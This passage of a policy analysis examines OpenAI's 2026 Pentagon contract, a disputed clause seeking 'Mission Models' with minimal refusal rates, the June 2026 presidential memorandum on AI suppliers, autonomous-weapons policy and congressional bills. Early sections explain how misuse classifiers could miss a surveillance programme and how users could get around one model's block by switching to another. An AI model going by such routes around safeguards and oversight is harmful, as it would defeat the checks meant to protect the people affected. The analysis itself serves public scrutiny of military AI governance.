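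A hypothetical example illustrates when Barak would be right. Suppose a surveillance programme sends a million requests and a classifier flags only 1 percent of them, which still produces 10,000 alerts. If the military also sends 100 million ordinary requests and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers get another 100,000 alerts, or ten false ones for every real one. They could still notice the programme if its alerts came from one office or followed a pattern. To do so, OpenAI's reviewers would need to see who sent each request and have time to look, and the company has not published whether they can.

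A block in one model also stops a task only if the other available models would block it too. GenAI.mil now offers ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, so a user can try Grok if ChatGPT blocks a request. The same could happen on classified networks if they offer several models for the same work.

OpenAI's engineers might notice uses of its system that classifiers miss. The amendment that Biddle obtained allows the company to place them in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. But their job is to help government employees set up and use the system, and Microsoft's experience in Israel suggests that staff who work closely with a military customer may not report what they see. Altman told employees on March 3 that Defense Secretary Hegseth would have final authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites.

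OpenAI's right to terminate the contract is weaker than it looks. Most of the published terms restate the law, so OpenAI could usually prove a violation only by showing that the Pentagon had acted illegally, and the Pentagon's lawyers would probably disagree. The government had also just threatened one of OpenAI's competitors with losses many times larger than its contract, which would make any supplier hesitate to leave.

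### The clause about refusals

Contract papers that emerged in September 2026 seemed to contradict OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described the papers, which the government had released after a lawsuit. They required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". The clause was in a version of the contract labelled P00003. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of that version.

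OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft, that the company had rejected it, and that the signed contract did not contain it. The Pentagon agreed that the phrase was in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. But the government's own lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version, and withdrew this only after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The reporters had asked for final documents only, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral party.)

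The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. If OpenAI is telling the truth, this is a small but real success for engagement, because a supplier objected to weakening its safeguards and the Pentagon gave way. If it is not, OpenAI promised a model that seldom refuses, then told the public three weeks later that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards". Neither side has released the unredacted page, which would settle the question.

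A military can have good reason to want a model that rarely refuses. It needs one that will discuss weapons, and the public version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes. But OpenAI counts refusals among its main protections, so a contract that minimised them would remove much of what it offered in place of Anthropic's restrictions.

### What happened after the signing

OpenAI's military business grew. On May 1 it signed another agreement to supply classified networks, which extended its work from military scenarios to everyday operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). The military version of ChatGPT opened on GenAI.mil on August 31, more than six months after OpenAI announced it. Its unclassified uses include filling out travel forms, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini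 in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). In November OpenAI helped NATO operators build and use AI agents in an exercise, according to Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026).

OpenAI repeated its red lines as it expanded, saying in a statement of principles on July 8 that its Pentagon contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", without the qualifications in the published clause. It also supported legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Which uses those were was still an open question in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in late November. Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Hiring from the Pentagon gives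 the company people who know how to influence the Pentagon, though they may also be inclined to see its side.

One of two wider changes OpenAI hoped for when it signed was a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and Pentagon officials, which it expected to become an important forum. The group could let suppliers raise concerns early, but the July 2025 contracts had already given four of them a formal channel for briefings and advice, and neither arrangement lets a supplier refuse anything.

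The other was that the Pentagon would offer the same terms to every AI company. The evidence so far suggests it did not. Google's classified agreement, signed two months later, reportedly requires Google to remove safeguards that block a lawful use, while OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its own safeguards. Either OpenAI got terms that Google did not, or it has less discretion than that phrase suggests. One unnamed company in the May agreements said its contract required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7, but Pentagon policy requires some human judgment anyway.

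There is no public sign that the Pentagon has broken OpenAI's terms, or that OpenAI has used them to block a military request. In September OpenAI said only that its tools refuse uses that cross its red lines. The Pentagon may have kept to the terms, or the terms may forbid little that it wanted to do. A breach on a classified network could also stay secret for years. Senators from both parties proposed a bill in October that would make the Pentagon create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Those requirements might eventually give Congress more information.

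### What signing won, and what Anthropic's refusal added

By signing, OpenAI got a written limit on the use of purchased data, the exclusion of intelligence agencies, at least temporarily, and, if its account is accurate, more technical control over its models than Anthropic ever had. No other company is known to have terms as good in a current agreement for classified work. The practical effect of these terms is unknown, and the Pentagon has since moved towards forbidding suppliers any control over lawful use, which puts the most valuable of these terms at risk.

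Anthropic's refusal probably helped OpenAI in two ways. The Pentagon had just ordered its only classified language model off its networks in the middle of a conflict, so it had a strong reason to reach agreement with a replacement quickly. The refusal also showed the public what to look for in a contract. Amodei had explained days earlier why bought data mattered, so critics could check OpenAI's text against his objection. OpenAI got a clause addressing that objection three days after the signing, when customers were leaving for Claude. It would presumably have had that language in the contract from the start if it could have got it by quiet negotiation.

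But Anthropic could not have written the clause from outside. Only a company still negotiating with the Pentagon could turn the public anger into contract language, so this episode is evidence for having some companies inside the negotiations and others outside. It is weaker evidence that either approach would have achieved much alone.

By signing, OpenAI also made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic. Altman said he wanted to reduce tensions, and OpenAI asked the government to resolve its dispute with Anthropic, but Hegseth signed the supply chain risk designation the day after the new surveillance language appeared. If OpenAI had also refused, the Pentagon would have had to rely on xAI's Grok, which few people then considered a full replacement for Claude, or wait for Google. Officials might have accepted firmer limits from all the companies, or they might have used the Defense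 Production Act, which Hegseth had already threatened to use against Anthropic, to force them to supply their models without any limits.

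## The June 2026 presidential memorandum and US military rules

Suppliers who favour engagement hope to change a military's own policies as well as a single contract. The US government rewrote its policies in 2026, after about two years of using Claude and three months after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. On June 5 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which sets AI policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Most of its new limits apply to suppliers.

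### What Trump ordered

The clause that matters most to suppliers requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Companies must also be unable to "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the clause covers what a supplier could do, a company that was able to switch off a system would fail the requirement even if it never did so.

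Trump added a penalty that requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The order also covers subcontractors. An agency head who thinks national security requires a supplier can grant a waiver of up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

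The memorandum does not define a "pattern" or require that the company get notice or a hearing, and companies cannot sue to enforce it. One refusal might not count as a pattern, but Anthropic had held its position for months, and officials could call that repeated conduct. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the policies into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

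Trump also gave Defense Secretary Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. A framework issued with Biden's memorandum had listed uses of AI forbidden to agencies, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights or taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In place of that list, the new memorandum has one sentence against censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

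### What suppliers can still do

The clause about disabling systems does not affect contract restrictions, because a written ban on some use of a model does not give the supplier the power to stop that use. The memorandum does not mention usage policies or the phrase "any lawful use". Hegseth's January order, which required that phrase in contracts, and the termination clause are what put pressure on restrictions. An agency head could decide that a supplier who insists on a ban is obstructing the policy of giving personnel the most advanced models "without delay".

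Anthropic's arrangement on classified networks already came close to meeting the new standard, because the company's only control over a running model was the refusals it had trained into Claude. It is unclear whether a trained refusal "degrades" a system, but if the government tested the model and accepted it with its refusals, the supplier has at least not changed what the government accepted.

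OpenAI is more exposed because it runs its own safety stack and claims full discretion over it. It could tighten a classifier overnight and block some uses of a system that troops depend on. Agency lawyers could decide that blocking one request is different from disabling a system, or require OpenAI to seek approval for each change to its classifiers. The government has redacted the part of OpenAI's contract that might settle this.

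The rule on modifications is easy to justify, because testing a model is of little use if the supplier can replace it the next day. But it also slows down repairs, since a developer that finds a dangerous error in a deployed model needs official approval before it can change the model's behaviour. The rule would have changed little for Anthropic, because each new version of Claude already had to pass the Pentagon's tests.

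The memorandum weakens AI companies' threat to leave more than their other sources of influence. A supplier can still decline to bid or let a contract expire, but agencies must ensure it cannot cut off a working system, as Microsoft cut off Unit 8200. When a model runs on the supplier's own cloud, ending the contract shuts the system down. OpenAI's right to terminate if the government breaks its terms therefore conflicts with this requirement, unless the company agrees to keep the service running during a handover. Trump also told agencies to bring in models from several vendors quickly, and allowed them to adapt open-source models or build their own, all of which make a departing supplier easier to replace.

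There is a good military case for the clause. Commanders cannot plan operations around software that a company might withdraw partway through, and a foreign hacker could gain control of a supplier's off-switch. Neither argument applies to a written restriction that government inspectors enforce. The Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's two bans, had its own staff check compliance and still met the new standard.

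### Surveillance, testing and accountability

Some clauses limit the government by requiring that AI use respect civil liberties and the laws that protect Americans' privacy. Commanders at every level remain accountable for this. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to these rights.

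The criticism is fair on surveillance, because a ban on unlawful surveillance does not cover the lawful kind that Amodei objected to. In principle, an agency would have to end its contract with a company that repeatedly helped it spy illegally, but the official responsible for ending the contract might be the one who had ordered the spying.

The testing clauses have more substance. Agencies may adopt only AI that is reliable and "controllable", meaning they can monitor what a system does and correct it. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Proper testing would address Amodei's worry about unreliable models in autonomous weapons.

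The Pentagon has few people to do this work, however. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that in February 2026 the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut funding for its already shrunken weapons-testing office by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

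### The overdue rewrite of Directive 3000.09

Hegseth's 90-day deadline passed on September 3, and by early December 2026 the Pentagon had not published an updated directive. The update may be late, or officials may have issued new rules without publishing them, since Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum. As far as the public knows, the 2023 version is still in force, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

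Trump's instruction only hints at what the new version will contain. He asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the rest of the memorandum, but did not mention human judgment. Crowell & Moring thought the update might radically change the American approach to AI warfare.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on June 12 to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or gave commanders less room for judgment. He had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS the following week for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He argued that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war.

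A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is wrong, or at least very loose, because the 2023 directive includes a process for approving weapons that attack without one. The official also said that responsibility for using AI lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is a reasonable account of who should answer for a strike, but it leaves little room for a supplier's safeguards.

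Holding the operator responsible does not guarantee that the operator will catch a mistake. Early in the war on Iran, US forces struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not report that AI chose the target, so the strike is weak evidence about AI, but it is better evidence that a chain of command can approve a strike based on bad information.

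Michael Horowitz, whom the Biden administration had put in charge of updating the directive in 2022, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that the current text was written to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. Horowitz was defending his own work, but the Pentagon's interests are closest to its critics' on reliability. Commanders can still misuse a reliable weapon, and Horowitz thought Congress could make a difference by legally requiring humans to make decisions about force.

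Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, said any policy on this technology would be out of date within six months, partly because adversaries keep introducing new capabilities. Trump ordered the Pentagon to review the directive every year, which would help keep it current. The reviews would also let the Pentagon loosen the rules every year, and OpenAI's published weapons clause depends on what those rules require.

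### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the rewrite was overdue, Hegseth began building an organisation to use more autonomous weapons. On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the schedule that the project's leaders issued on November 30:

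| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers, including its power to buy equipment |
| January 7, 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. If Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, so the project could go ahead in a weaker form without a new law.

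The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly. The more of them one operator supervises, the less attention each attack gets, and "appropriate" human judgment may come to mean a single decision to launch a swarm. Many of these drones will run small programs of their own rather than a large language model, so companies such as OpenAI could stay out of most of this work. They would still have to decide whether to build software that directs swarms, like the voice-controlled system that Google declined to develop in February.

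### How much the dispute with Anthropic explains

The administration would probably have loosened the rules on military AI even without the dispute. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed, and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) also stresses speed. The dispute does not seem to explain the Autonomous Warfare Command either. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had already ordered a single manager for unmanned systems, and he justified the command by pointing to the power of cheap drones against expensive weapons.

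The parts about suppliers, by contrast, seem to respond to the dispute with Anthropic. Trump complained of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", of which the Pentagon's reliance on Claude was the obvious example, and wanted a supply chain that nobody could cut off during a conflict. The order to end subcontracts addresses the government's complaint in court that contractors had built Claude into their products. The waivers would let the NSA keep its Anthropic model. Freedberg's report also described the memorandum as an attempt to avoid a repeat of the dispute.

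Hegseth issued his January order after the Pentagon had privately made the same demand of Anthropic, but before the dispute became public. Anthropic's resistance may therefore have hardened the policy, but it did not create it.

Engagement has therefore had little visible effect on the executive branch's own rules. The memorandum provides only one thing Anthropic wanted, more testing, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to want weapons that work. Refusal did not improve the rules either, and it probably led the government to close off some of the tools that later suppliers could have used. A quiet supplier might have kept those tools longer, although the January order already targeted the most important one, the contract restriction.

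### What Congress might write into law

Refusal seems to have had more effect in Congress. Arms Control Today linked several Senate bills in June to unease about the administration's new AI policies, including its treatment of Anthropic. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced one bill on June 2, three days before the memorandum. On June 4, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on human judgment in the use of force. On June 8, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which sets design and safety requirements for weapons. Another bill, S. 4656, covers both autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's contracts for AI models.

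The proposal that got furthest was in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation act, which the committee finished on June 10. Republicans, who held the majority, accepted a text that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It would:

- turn the directive's senior review of autonomous weapons into law, so that a defense secretary could not abolish it by memo;
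- require that operators can supervise these weapons, intervene and shut them down;
- make the Pentagon keep records of how a weapon selected its targets;
- create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- forbid AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records may matter most, because outsiders could check almost none of the limits that suppliers have negotiated. According to NOTUS, the draft would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. This would widen the rule considerably, because the directive's review does not cover planning software such as Maven. But the draft does not specify how much judgment is appropriate, so a hurried officer's approval might be enough.

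The draft is weaker on surveillance. NOTUS reports that it would stop the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, but Arms Control Today found its protections less specific than those in other Democratic bills. Unlike Gillibrand's bill, it would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. It also supports the Pentagon's wider plans. Senators want the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and the Senate Armed Services Committee listed permission for a robotics and autonomous systems command among its reforms months before Hegseth announced his command.

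The House version would require the Pentagon to write rules but mostly lets it decide what they contain. The House Armed Services Committee included sections on reporting AI incidents, deploying models quickly and updating the policy on autonomous systems. Congress took a similar approach in the act for fiscal year 2026, which, according to LawAI, requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the models it uses.

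By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). That month the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress to put guardrails in the act. Congress had not enacted it by early December. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and because the House defers to the Pentagon, negotiators will probably weaken or drop some of the Senate's requirements.

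Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Any stand-alone bill that has not passed by then lapses. Its sponsors will be in a much better position when they reintroduce it, since most of them are Democrats and Reed is the senior Democrat on the committee that writes the Senate's defence bill. If the current Congress finishes the 2027 defence act in December, as Congress usually does, the new majority's best opportunity will be the 2028 act.

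Trump could veto a bill that restricts the military's use of AI, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. That makes a stand-alone ban on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance unlikely before 2029. Limits written into the annual defence act have a better chance, because Congress passes the act every year with support from both parties. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days.
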